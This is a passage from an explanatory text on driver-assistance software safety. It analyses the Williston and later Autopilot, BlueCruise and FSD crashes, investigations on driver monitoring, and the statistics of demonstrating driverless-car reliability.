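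Other car makers had accepted the same trade-off. A project sponsored by NHTSA, which reported in 2011, tested systems in crossing collisions and found that they usually recognised the other vehicle very late or not at all. Its engineers did not expect automatic braking for crossing traffic soon, partly because it risked more false braking. After the Williston crash, NHTSA asked a dozen car makers and several large suppliers about their automatic braking through model year 2016, and none said it was designed for crossing traffic. On a test track, a 2015 Tesla and a 2015 Mercedes both avoided most rear-end collisions, but neither responded effectively to a crossing vehicle.

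The camera's limited training isn't a complete explanation, though. With cruise control on, the Tesla could also brake for an object in its path that the camera detected but could not classify. The NTSB notes that the radar had to detect the object too. The log contains no sign that both sensors detected the trailer, and it does not show whether the camera, the radar or both missed it.

The camera images might have helped, but the car saved them only when it issued a collision warning or braked automatically, and it did neither at Williston. Investigators recovered eight images, all from an earlier, unrelated event.

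### Was there a neural network?

Neither agency mentions neural networks. NHTSA's description of the image collection implies that Mobileye's classifier had learned from examples, but it could have been a deep network or an older classifier built on hand-designed features. The official findings don't establish how much of the EyeQ3's processing on this car, if any, used a deep network.

This makes the crash a better example of a problem that affects any trained classifier than of a fault specific to deep learning. If a classifier is trained on images of the backs of vehicles, engineers have little reason to expect it to recognise a vehicle from the side, and in this case they had not required it to.

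### The white trailer and the bright sky

Tesla first publicly described the crash at the end of June 2016. Automotive Fleet quoted the company as saying that neither the driver nor the software had noticed the trailer's white side "against a brightly lit sky". Tesla also called the circumstances of the impact extremely rare.

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) took up this explanation in *DeepXplore*, a paper on automated testing of neural networks, citing Williston as an example of what can go wrong in deep learning systems. They write that Autopilot failed to recognise the trailer because of its colour against the sky and its "high ride height", and that Tesla's test set had not included such a case. Tesla, however, had mentioned the height to explain how the car passed under the trailer.

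The explanation could be partly right, since a white trailer may well have had little contrast with the sky, and without images nobody can rule that out. But the sun was high and behind the Tesla, so it lit the side of the trailer facing the car, and a witness said glare was not a problem. More importantly, the explanation implies that the car would have braked for a trailer of another colour. The track tests don't support that, since the Tesla did not respond effectively to crossing vehicles there either.

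The situation was not especially rare either. Crashes at intersections make up 36 percent of all crashes, according to research cited by the NTSB. Vehicles often cross the road, but the designers had not intended the braking system to respond to them. The industry already knew about this problem, whereas calling it a "corner case", as Pei and colleagues do, suggests that more varied testing would have uncovered it.

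Within days, Mobileye said in a statement carried by Electrek that current automatic braking was for rear-end collisions and that its systems would begin detecting vehicles turning across the car's path in 2018. Tesla replied that Autopilot was its own design and combined many components. The two companies ended their partnership that summer. Mobileye's chairman, Amnon Shashua, later told Reuters, in an interview published by Fortune (2016), that Tesla had been "pushing the envelope in terms of safety". Both companies had a commercial interest in who was blamed, but the official findings match Mobileye's account of what automatic braking could do.

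NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2017 without identifying a defect, having found no incident in which the systems failed to perform as designed. The NTSB wrote in September that the car's control system "was not designed to, and did not, identify the truck". It gave the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. It added that Autopilot's design had contributed to this overreliance by letting the car driver disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla had warned against.

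The agencies agree about the sensors, but NHTSA thought that Tesla had dealt adequately with the risk of misuse, and the NTSB concluded that monitoring the steering wheel was not an effective way to keep the driver engaged. They may differ partly because NHTSA took into account a September 2016 update, version 8, while the NTSB was explaining a crash that happened under version 7.1. The update temporarily disabled Autosteer after three warnings. It also cut the time before the first warning to two minutes at highway speed with no vehicle ahead, though a car at 74 mph still travels almost two and a half miles in that time.

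### From fault to accident at Williston

The chain from fault to accident, introduced with the Therac-25, helps to separate these causes.

| Link | At Williston | How certain it is |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | The braking requirements left out crossing traffic, while the software allowed Autopilot on roads that have it and accepted an occasional touch of the wheel as attention | The facts are well documented, but engineers disagree on whether to call them faults |
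| Error | The car's internal picture of the road contained no obstacle | The log supports this, but does not show which sensor missed the trailer |
| Failure | The car kept its speed and gave no warning | Certain as an event, but a failure only under some definitions |
| Hazard | The car was travelling at highway speed where traffic could cross, and neither the system nor the driver was guarding against it | Well supported, though the reason for the driver's inattention is unknown |
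| Accident | The truck turned without yielding and the car hit it | Certain |

The hazard existed before the truck appeared, because Autopilot could not handle crossing traffic. The driver had last switched it on about six minutes earlier, and the trip looked normal as long as nothing crossed the car's path. The truck driver's mistake turned the hazard into an accident, so the NTSB lists that mistake first in its statement of cause. But drivers often misjudge gaps, and a safe design has to allow for that.

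The driver's inattention was the immediate reason nobody braked, and it also removed the only protection against crossing traffic that the design provided. In a Level 2 car, the driver is part of the safety system, so a crash caused by "human error" can also be a design problem if the design depends on people doing something they are known to do badly. The NTSB cites research showing that people are poor at monitoring automation.

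### Was it a software fault?

In the narrow sense, a software fault is a place where the code departs from its specification, such as the Therac-25's misplaced instruction. Nobody has found such a fault in the Williston crash. NHTSA's reconstruction team found no anomalies in the system's performance, and another Tesla and a Mercedes also failed to respond in the track tests, which makes a one-off malfunction unlikely.

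It is reasonable to infer from the car's behaviour that the code met its specification, but neither agency describes reviewing the source code to confirm this. Tesla extracted the data and converted it with its own software, and the NTSB complained that nobody could analyse such records independently of the manufacturer.

The case for calling the crash a software fault is much stronger if the term includes flaws in the requirements. Braking only for rear-end collisions is sensible on a road without crossing traffic, and letting drivers switch on Autopilot is reasonable if they watch the road. Tesla's requirements allowed the two to be combined when neither condition held, which is a functional insufficiency rather than a malfunction.

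The distinction matters for deciding what to fix. Training the camera's classifier on side views of trailers might not have saved the driver, because the system also needed confirmation from the radar. Restricting Autopilot to limited-access roads would have made it unavailable on US-27A, regardless of what the sensors could detect. The driver might still have been inattentive while steering himself, but he could hardly have kept his hands off the wheel for minutes at a time. Stricter monitoring of the driver might also have helped. A new United Nations regulation, which the NTSB expected to take effect in early 2018, required a visual warning after 15 seconds of hands-off driving and a controlled switch-off after a minute.

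### The case for calling it a defect

"Defect" has a broader meaning in US vehicle safety law than "software fault" has in engineering, so a product can be defective even if all its code is correct. NHTSA, citing a 1975 court decision, explains that an unreasonable risk from an owner's misuse can be a safety defect if the misuse is reasonably foreseeable.

The misuse at Williston was foreseeable by NHTSA's own account, which described distractions of more than seven seconds as uncommon but foreseeable. Tesla's engineers had considered that drivers might stop paying attention, fall asleep or use Autopilot outside its intended conditions. NHTSA accepts that drivers do not always read the manual, and says manufacturers must design "with the inattentive driver in mind". Yet the system Tesla released let this driver go nearly six minutes between alerts without detecting his hands on the wheel,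 even though it could have identified the road as unsuitable.

NHTSA said that Tesla had evaluated the misuse and addressed the unreasonable risk, but it supplied little evidence that the measures worked. Its most prominent figure was that crashes with airbag deployment fell by almost 40 percent per mile after Tesla installed Autosteer. But the "after" miles included miles driven with Autosteer off, and only about a third of the cars had any mileage from before they received Autopilot, so the two rates come largely from different cars. A later critique, *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim*, disputes the figure. Even a reliable overall crash rate would not show that the safeguards against inattention were adequate.

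Tesla's own description of the braking system gives some reason to call the Williston crash a malfunction after all. The company told The Verge that since January 2016 Autopilot had braked for "any interruption of the ground plane" in the car's path that matched a consistent radar signature. The ground plane is the road surface ahead, and a trailer across both lanes would seem to interrupt it. If that was the specification, the car arguably did not meet it. Tesla can reply that the radar condition was not satisfied, and no record contradicts that. But a requirement to brake for any obstruction is at best badly written if its exception is large enough to cover a 53-foot trailer.

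The main argument in Tesla's defence, that a driver aid is not defective just because it has limits, is a good defence of the automatic braking but a weaker one of Autopilot as a whole. Ordinary cruise control will also drive into a truck, and it is not recalled for that. No competitor's system would have been designed to brake for this truck either, and Tesla displayed a reminder to keep both hands on the wheel each time a driver switched on Autosteer. But ordinary cruise control leaves the driver steering, which makes it harder to look away for long. Autopilot took over the steering as well, which made inattention easier, and Tesla then relied on the driver's attention to cover what the sensors could not detect.

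On this evidence, the unenforced road limits and weak monitoring can fairly be called design defects, but it is misleading to call the failure to detect the truck a "software fault". NHTSA did not call them defects, but it stated that closing the case was not a finding that no defect existed. In a later investigation of Autopilot, NHTSA reviewed a fatal crash from July 2023 in Warrenton, Virginia, in which a Tesla on a rural highway struck the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path.

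## Can a supervising driver make up for the software's limits?

A supervising driver can only partly make up for the software's limits. Drivers catch many of its mistakes, but people are poor at watching a machine when they rarely have to intervene, and they tend to watch it less closely as it improves. Since the 2016 crash at Williston, car makers have introduced better ways of checking that drivers pay attention, and some now limit where their systems work, but investigators have found serious gaps in these safeguards too.

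### The argument and its assumption

In a driver assistance (Level 2) system, the software may miss things because a human is there to catch them. The safety argument amounts to a multiplication:

uncorrected mistakes per mile = software mistakes per mile × share the driver fails to correct

As an invented example, suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake once every 100 miles and the driver fails to correct one in 1,000. That leaves one uncorrected mistake every 100,000 miles. If the developers reduce the software's dangerous mistakes to one every 10,000 miles and the driver stays equally alert, uncorrected mistakes fall to one every 10 million miles. But after weeks of uneventful trips the driver may fail to correct one in ten, which puts the rate back at one every 100,000 miles. The argument that a supervising driver can make up for the software's limits assumes that drivers stay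 about as alert when the software improves.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but then rely on a person to monitor the automation and handle whatever they couldn't automate. She cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people couldn't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happened. She also pointed out that operators who seldom do a task by hand lose the skill, yet have to step in when conditions are unusual.

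People tend to check a usually reliable system too little, which researchers call "automation complacency". The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) cites decades of evidence for it from several industries. A driver's mind may also wander, or the driver may deliberately misuse the system. In an earlier crash in Mountain View, California, the driver was playing a game on his phone while his car steered.

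### What drivers do when the car steers

Ian Reagan of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and colleagues (2021) lent cars to 20 volunteers for four weeks. Some of the cars could steer as well as control their speed. By the end, the drivers of those cars were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as handling a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. The sample was small, but the change is consistent with complacency. Morando and colleagues (2021) studied 290 occasions when drivers switched off Tesla's Autopilot on a highway and found that the drivers looked at the road less before taking over than afterwards. Drivers may look away mostly when the road is easy, so neither result translates directly into a crash rate.

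A driver who has looked away needs time to regain control. In a simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton (2017), 26 drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds to take over when prompted in non-emergency conditions, and tended to take longer if they had been reading. People react faster in an emergency, but a Level 2 system may not prompt the driver, who must then first notice that something is wrong.

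Crash files show what happens when the driver doesn't notice. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) analyses crashes in which Autopilot was reportedly in use. In 109 frontal collisions, investigators could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver:

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
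| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

Based on the braking figures used for Williston, a driver at 74 mph can stop for a stationary obstacle that comes into view about 3.6 seconds ahead. So an attentive driver would probably have had time to stop in more than half of these crashes. Drivers did not brake or braked less than a second before impact in 82 percent of the 135 incidents with usable data on the driver's response.

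These numbers cover only the cases in which supervision failed. Nobody reports the times a driver braked for a truck the software had missed, so the files can't show what share of the software's mistakes drivers fail to correct.

In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the Highway Loss Data Institute compared crash records and insurance claims for Nissan and BMW models with different equipment. They found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes beyond what simpler features, such as automatic emergency braking, already prevent. Such records usually show whether a car had the system but not whether the driver was using it, which could hide a modest benefit or harm. Still, the findings give little support to the idea that a driver supervising the software is much safer than a driver with good automatic emergency braking.

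### Delray Beach and the limits of a timer

After the Williston crash, the NTSB sent six car makers its recommendation on road limits and asked them to find better ways of sensing whether drivers were engaged. Five replied, and in October 2021 the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, complained in a letter to the sixth, Tesla, that it still had not officially replied.

By then another Tesla had gone under a crossing truck. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes the crash, which happened in Delray Beach, Florida, on 1 March 2019. A truck on a farm's access road slowed at a stop sign without fully stopping, then pulled across US Highway 441 at about 11 mph. The driver of a Model 3 travelling at 69 mph neither braked nor steered away, and the car hit the trailer just behind its midpoint. The impact sheared off the car's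 roof, the driver died, and the car rolled on for 1,680 feet.

The NTSB gave almost the same probable cause as at Williston, and again criticised a design that let the driver disengage from driving. This time it listed as contributing factors Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for, and NHTSA's failure to develop a way to check that manufacturers had such limits.

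Stricter hands-on warnings would probably not have helped. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, the driver switched Autopilot on only about ten seconds before the impact, and the car did not detect his hands on the wheel for just under eight seconds. A system that first warned drivers after 15 seconds would not have warned him. Automatically restricting Autopilot to limited-access roads would have prevented him from switching it on.

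### Three ways to check, and what each one misses

Steering-torque sensing, the method Autopilot used at Williston, doesn't detect where the driver is looking, so a driver can satisfy it with one hand on the wheel while reading a phone in the other. It can also give false warnings to an attentive driver who holds the wheel too lightly.

A camera pointed at the driver comes closer to measuring attention. Ford's BlueCruise system, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways, has one on the steering column. The version the NTSB examined started a timer when the driver looked away from the road and alerted the driver after five seconds. Even a brief look ahead normally reset the timer.

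On 24 February 2024 a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise hit a stationary Honda at about 75 mph on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. In the last five seconds the Ford's driver looked at the central screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and after each look he glanced back at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. He looked away for four of the five seconds, but the system classified him as attentive because each glance at the road reset its timer, which never passed 1.6 seconds. He had received alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, and the NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. The European New Car Assessment Programme already requires monitoring systems to detect repeated glances like these for its top safety ratings.

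A week later in Philadelphia, another Mach-E hit two stopped cars at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone, killing both of their drivers. The Mach-E's driver had been drinking and was probably using her phone, but the car's camera recorded her as looking towards the windscreen. Investigators recreated her position in a similar car and asked a test driver to look at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. The system consistently classified him as looking at the road. Ford had not designed the camera to detect drowsiness or impairment, and even a camera that recognised the phone could not detect whether a driver looking at the road was paying attention to it.

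Automatic road restriction uses a map and satellite positioning to exclude situations the software can't handle, rather than measuring the driver's attention. Ford allows hands-free driving only on certain mapped, limited-access highways. But both of these crashes happened on such highways, because a car can stop on any road. Hands-free mode switched off in work zones only if lanes were closed or narrowed. Ford also offered a hands-on mode that drivers could use on any type of road.

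| Check | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Steering torque | A force on the wheel | Where the driver is looking, or whether the driver is thinking about the road |
| Driver camera | The direction of the eyes and head | Whether the driver has understood the scene; in Ford's version, also a phone in the line of sight or many short glances away |
| Road restriction | Whether the map shows an approved road | The driver's attention, or a hazard that isn't on the map |

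The three methods cover different gaps, so a car can usefully combine them. The Delray Beach crash showed the need for a road restriction, and the San Antonio crash showed the need for a camera that adds up glances over a longer period. Neither measure would have dealt with the speeding in the Philadelphia crash. The NTSB also recommended that Ford keep automatic emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use and reduce how far above the speed limit drivers can set BlueCruise.

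In both Ford crashes, the software had a familiar weakness in responding to stationary vehicles. Above 65 mph, the cruise control did not slow for vehicles that its sensors had never detected moving, because Ford wanted to avoid false alarms. Emergency braking could in principle respond to stationary vehicles, but Ford told investigators that it would not expect current camera-and-radar systems to do so under such conditions. Unnecessary braking has so far looked like the smaller danger, at least for Tesla. NHTSA closed its investigation into unexpected braking in Tesla vehicles in July 2026 because the demonstrated hazard was low, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

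### The Autopilot recall

NHTSA closed its Williston investigation in 2017 without identifying a defect, but took a much harsher view seven years later. Its *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) reports on 956 crashes and sets aside about half because the data were insufficient, the other vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use or the crash was otherwise unrelated. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. The agency identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a role, and concluded that weak checks on the driver, combined with loose limits on Autopilot's operation, had left a "critical safety gap".

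NHTSA also found a problem with how Autopilot shared the steering with the driver. Competing systems let the driver adjust the steering and then resumed by themselves. Autopilot resisted at first, then switched its steering off but left cruise control on. In 55 crashes from the more detailed part of the analysis, drivers appear to have switched off Autopilot's steering without realising it. In 43 of these, the crash came less than five seconds later.

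In December 2023, Tesla filed a recall covering about two million cars and sent them a software update. According to Teslarati, the changes included extra checks when drivers used Autosteer outside controlled-access highways, and eventual suspension from Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to show that they were paying attention. The update made it harder, but still possible, to use Autosteer carelessly on a road like US 441. By the end of 2025, 2,007,492 cars had been updated, almost 99 percent of the total (NHTSA, *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838*, 2026).

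Installing an update doesn't show that it works. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), which opened a new inquiry the day the old one closed, lists 20 crashes in updated cars, none with a reported injury. The agency's preliminary tests had also raised concerns, and Tesla had told it that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion since, so it is still unclear whether the recall made drivers more attentive.

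### The Florida verdict

A jury has decided who was responsible for a crash involving Tesla's Autopilot. On 25 April 2019, a Model S with Autopilot on drove through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph while its driver bent down to look for a dropped phone. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver admitted he was distracted and settled separately with Angulo and the Benavides family.

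In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible for the crash, according to the financial news site Parameter. It awarded about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports that jurors thought Autopilot's design and rollout had helped enable the driver's inattention. According to Fortune (2025), Tesla has said that its technology had nothing to do with the crash. Tesla points out that the driver had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control.

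Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla's appeal is pending, so the verdict could still be overturned. In July the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and other groups asked the appeals court to throw out the award, arguing that it would create a duty to adopt safety features that are not standard. The verdict is a finding about legal responsibility under Florida law and does not establish that any component malfunctioned. It matters because the jury held the manufacturer liable even though it found the driver mainly at fault.

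### When the software acts and the driver has to react

Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is harder to supervise than Autopilot because it also handles junctions and turns. At Williston the software failed to act, and the driver had several seconds to notice. Software that drives in a city can also take a wrong action, such as pulling away at a red light. A car accelerating gently from a standstill, at 2 metres per second squared, travels 4 metres in two seconds and 9 metres in three. That can put it in the path of crossing traffic before even an attentive driver has understood what it is doing and braked.

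In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.9 million Teslas. Its *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 injuries and no deaths. Most reports involved red lights or driving into opposing lanes. Six crash reports describe a Tesla entering a junction against a red light, at least sometimes after stopping completely. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests a repeatable fault. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since addressed the issue there.

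Many of the reports are drivers' complaints, and NHTSA has not concluded that the system is defective. The agency had 62 complaints by December 2025, when it sent Tesla a long list of questions. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asks the company to assess, for each crash, whether an attentive driver could have intervened. If the answer is often no, better driver monitoring won't solve the problem. The agency does not appear to have published a finding yet.

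A separate NHTSA investigation concerns glare, dust and other conditions that impair the cameras. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021 and relies on software to detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system warned the driver only immediately before impact or not at all. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that a later update might have affected three of the nine. NHTSA escalated the investigation in March 2026. An attentive driver can see fog without a warning but can't tell how badly it affects the cameras.

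### Katy, the freeway stops and what "engaged" means

On 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told the sheriff's office he had been using an automated driving system. Tesla denied that the system was responsible. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's self-driving work, said the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down and had kept the pedal pressed after the crash, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe of fatal Tesla crash into Texas home* (2026).

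The investigators' data support the main part of that denial. The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report from July, states that the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving but then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100 percent. The car was going faster than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit. Prosecutors had already charged him with manslaughter on 1 July, according to the local news site Covering Katy. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause or explained why he pressed the pedal. On present evidence, the Katy crash is a poor example of software failing to see something. A driver who can correct the software can also override it when it is driving safely.

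Two other deaths became public in September 2026. TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes* describes Teslas that stopped on freeways in Seminole County, Florida, and Mesa, Arizona, in October 2025 and were then hit by other vehicles. Electrek had connected the crashes to redacted federal filings, which suggest that a driver assistance system had been on shortly before impact but do not establish why the cars stopped. The software may have braked when nothing was in the way, the driver may have stopped the car, or the car may have stopped because its driver had ignored the warnings. Autopilot was already designed to stop the car after ignored warnings in 2016, and a stationary car in a live lane is itself a hazard.

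Electrek explains that under the federal reporting rule, a crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. At 70 mph a car covers more than half a mile in that time, and the driver may have taken over long before the collision. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further deaths in November based on such filings. A count of these reports includes software failures, driver failures and crashes that neither could have prevented.

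Better records would help separate them. In the San Antonio crash, the main BlueCruise module saved nothing, and in Philadelphia it saved only two seconds of data from before the impact. Since July 2024 the European Union has required all new passenger cars to record the state of their safety systems for the 30 seconds before a crash. NHTSA had planned to consider recording requirements for partial automation in the United States, but dropped the plan in 2025.

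## How reliable must the software be, and how much driving would show it?

A driverless car has nobody to correct the software's mistakes, so the system must be reliable enough by itself. To match human drivers in the United States, it must cause no more than about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it meets this rate, and billions of miles to show that it is modestly better than human drivers. Aviation's target for the worst failures, about one in a billion flight hours, is too low for any test programme to demonstrate. Developers can use other evidence to reduce the driving needed, but this requires assumptions that are hard to check.

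### The targets

Under US and European rules, an aircraft failure that would prevent safe flight and landing must be "extremely improbable". Regulators' guidance interprets this as a probability of about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) explains where the figure comes from. Suppose an airliner model has 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10 million hours. If each aircraft has ten systems and each system can fail catastrophically in ten ways, there are 100 kinds of catastrophic failure. If each kind occurs once per billion flight hours, the fleet would have, on average, about one catastrophic failure in its lifetime.

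A second derivation starts from the accident record of older aircraft, which had about one serious accident per million hours. System failures caused about a tenth of them. Dividing that tenth among the same 100 kinds of failure also gives 10⁻⁹ per hour.

The target covers one kind of failure, not the whole aircraft. Less severe failures have looser targets, 10⁻⁷ per hour for the next category and 10⁻⁵ for the one after. The US Federal Aviation Administration treats such numbers as an aid to engineering judgement. Its current guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), describes one acceptable way to comply with the rule, and manufacturers may propose others.

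ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics, sets numerical targets for random hardware failures, such as a chip wearing out or radiation flipping a memory cell, but sets no failure rate for software. It grades hazards from A to D. For grade D, which might include a sudden loss of steering at speed, the target is fewer than 10⁻⁸ random hardware failures per hour. For grades B and C, it is fewer than 10⁻⁷.

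People usually judge driverless cars against human drivers. NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026) puts the 2025 death rate on US roads at 1.10 per 100 million miles, down from 1.19 in 2024. The rate for the first half of 2026 was 1.02, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, compared with 1.05 in the first half of 2025. These half-year rates aren't comparable with full-year rates because the rate tends to be higher in the second half.

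At an average of 25 mph, 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles is one death every 3.6 million hours. That is far more frequent than one in a billion hours, but the road figure includes deaths from all causes, including drunk driving and burst tyres.

### Why software has levels of rigour instead of failure rates

Engineers can measure how often a hardware part fails by running many copies until some wear out. Software doesn't wear out. A fault is present from the first day, and every copy has it. The NASA researchers Butler and Finelli write in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that a program is, in this sense, simply correct or incorrect. But its inputs are unpredictable, so a faulty program still fails at some average rate. The rate depends on where people use the program. For example, Autopilot was much more likely to meet a crossing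 truck on US-27A than on a road without junctions.

Aviation standards assign software a level of rigour according to the worst effect its failure could have. DO-178B, the version Rushby describes, has 66 objectives for Level A, the strictest, such as reviewing requirements and tracing them to code. Level B has 65, Level C 57 and Level D 28. The failures that Level A software can contribute to must be a hundred times rarer than those at Level B. Developers have to meet only one more objective for Level A, but they must also have more of the work checked independently.

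Rushby calls this a conundrum because the objectives concern correctness, while the targets are failure rates. He favours other researchers' explanation that the extra work makes the software more likely to have no dangerous faults at all. If a program has a 99.9 percent chance of being free of them, its chance of ever failing dangerously is at most 0.1 percent, however long it runs. This explanation is little help with a neural network that interprets camera images. The National Academies expect such networks always to make some errors, so the chance that one is perfect is practically zero.

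The successor standard, DO-178C, gives no guidance on predicting reliability from measurements of the development process. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the standard's explanation that available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

Levels of rigour have a good record in aviation. Rushby wrote in 2011 that nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to a software error. He partly credited the industry's caution, its thorough accident investigations and the slow pace of change in aircraft design. Then two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after flight-control software relying on a single faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. The software largely did what its requirements specified, so more checking of the code against them would not have helped. Driving software also changes much faster than aircraft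 do, so it lacks one of the conditions Rushby thought had made the approach work.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that it is unreasonable to exempt software when engineers quantify every other risk in a system. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that a failure rate can be established in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Developers who only follow a standard may therefore miss chances to reduce risk.

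### Three divided by the distance

The simplest test is to operate the system and wait for failures. Suppose it fails at a constant average rate of λ per mile, and that one failure doesn't affect the chance of another. The probability of driving n miles without a failure is then

(1 − λ)ⁿ ≈ e^(−λn)

If a fleet has driven n miles without a failure, λ is probably low, but the fleet could also have been lucky. The usual convention is to find the rate at which such luck would have a probability of only 5 percent:

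e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / n ≈ 3/n

Dividing 3 by the number of failure-free miles driven gives the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. After a million failure-free miles, for example, the bound is 3 failures per million miles. For 99 percent confidence, the numerator is 4.6 instead of 3.

Showing that a system fails at most once in a billion hours would require 3 billion hours of operation without a failure, which would take a single unit about 340,000 years. Even the car standard's rate of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour would take one unit about 34,000 years to show.

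In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. They used the 2013 death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, which is almost the same as the rate for 2025. The cars would have to drive 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million, miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years.

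A fleet only as safe as human drivers would average three deaths in 275 million miles, so it would have only a 5 percent chance of having none and passing the test. A fleet twice as safe would pass 22 percent of the time, and one ten times as safe 74 percent of the time. The test can continue after a death, but the fleet then needs about 435 million miles in total to support the same claim, or about 580 million after two deaths.

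The result also holds only if the test miles resemble the driving the cars will do later, with the same mix of roads and weather. Driving 275 million miles in dry, sunny suburbs would provide very little evidence of how reliably the cars drive in snow.

### Showing that the cars are better than people

Showing that a fleet is at least as safe as human drivers is easier than measuring its death rate or showing a small improvement. A count of x deaths has a standard deviation of roughly √x. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent, with 95 percent confidence, therefore requires (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. At the human death rate, a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach that count.

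Kalra and Paddock then supposed that the cars were 20 percent safer than people. Driving 5 billion miles would give a 50 percent chance of finding a statistically significant improvement. Raising that chance to 80 percent would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the fleet of 100 cars. If the cars were only 5 percent safer, the same 80 percent chance would require 215 billion miles, because each halving of the difference roughly quadruples the distance.

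Injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so they need less driving:

| What the fleet has to show, with 95 percent confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, with no such event during the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
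| An improvement of 20 percent, with an 80 percent chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

These distances assume that the death rate for human drivers is known exactly, but the rate changes over time. In 1994 it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles. Allowing for this uncertainty would increase the miles required.

The largest mileage requirements apply only when the improvement to be shown is small. If the cars were five times as safe as human drivers, a fleet that drove 580 million miles would have about an 87 percent chance of two deaths or fewer, few enough to show that it was safer. Fleets have also grown. When RAND published its report, Google had 55 test cars that had driven about 1.3 million miles in six years. Waymo, the successor to Google's project, passed 100 million driverless miles in 2025.

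A larger fleet shortens the test but exposes more people to an unproven system. In *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Kalra (2016) points out that 10,000 cars could drive the 275 million miles in six weeks. She calls widespread deployment "the true test" and warns that overly strict standards might prevent it from ever happening. But if those cars were three times as dangerous as human drivers, about nine people would die in those six weeks unless someone stopped the test early. Knowing how much evidence a deployment would produce does not settle whether the public should bear that risk.

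### Looking for a shortcut

Butler and Finelli looked for a statistical method that could show, with less testing, that software meets aviation's reliability targets. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, the average time to its first failure is 10 billion hours. Running one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average, and running 10,000 copies at once until one of them failed would take 114 years.

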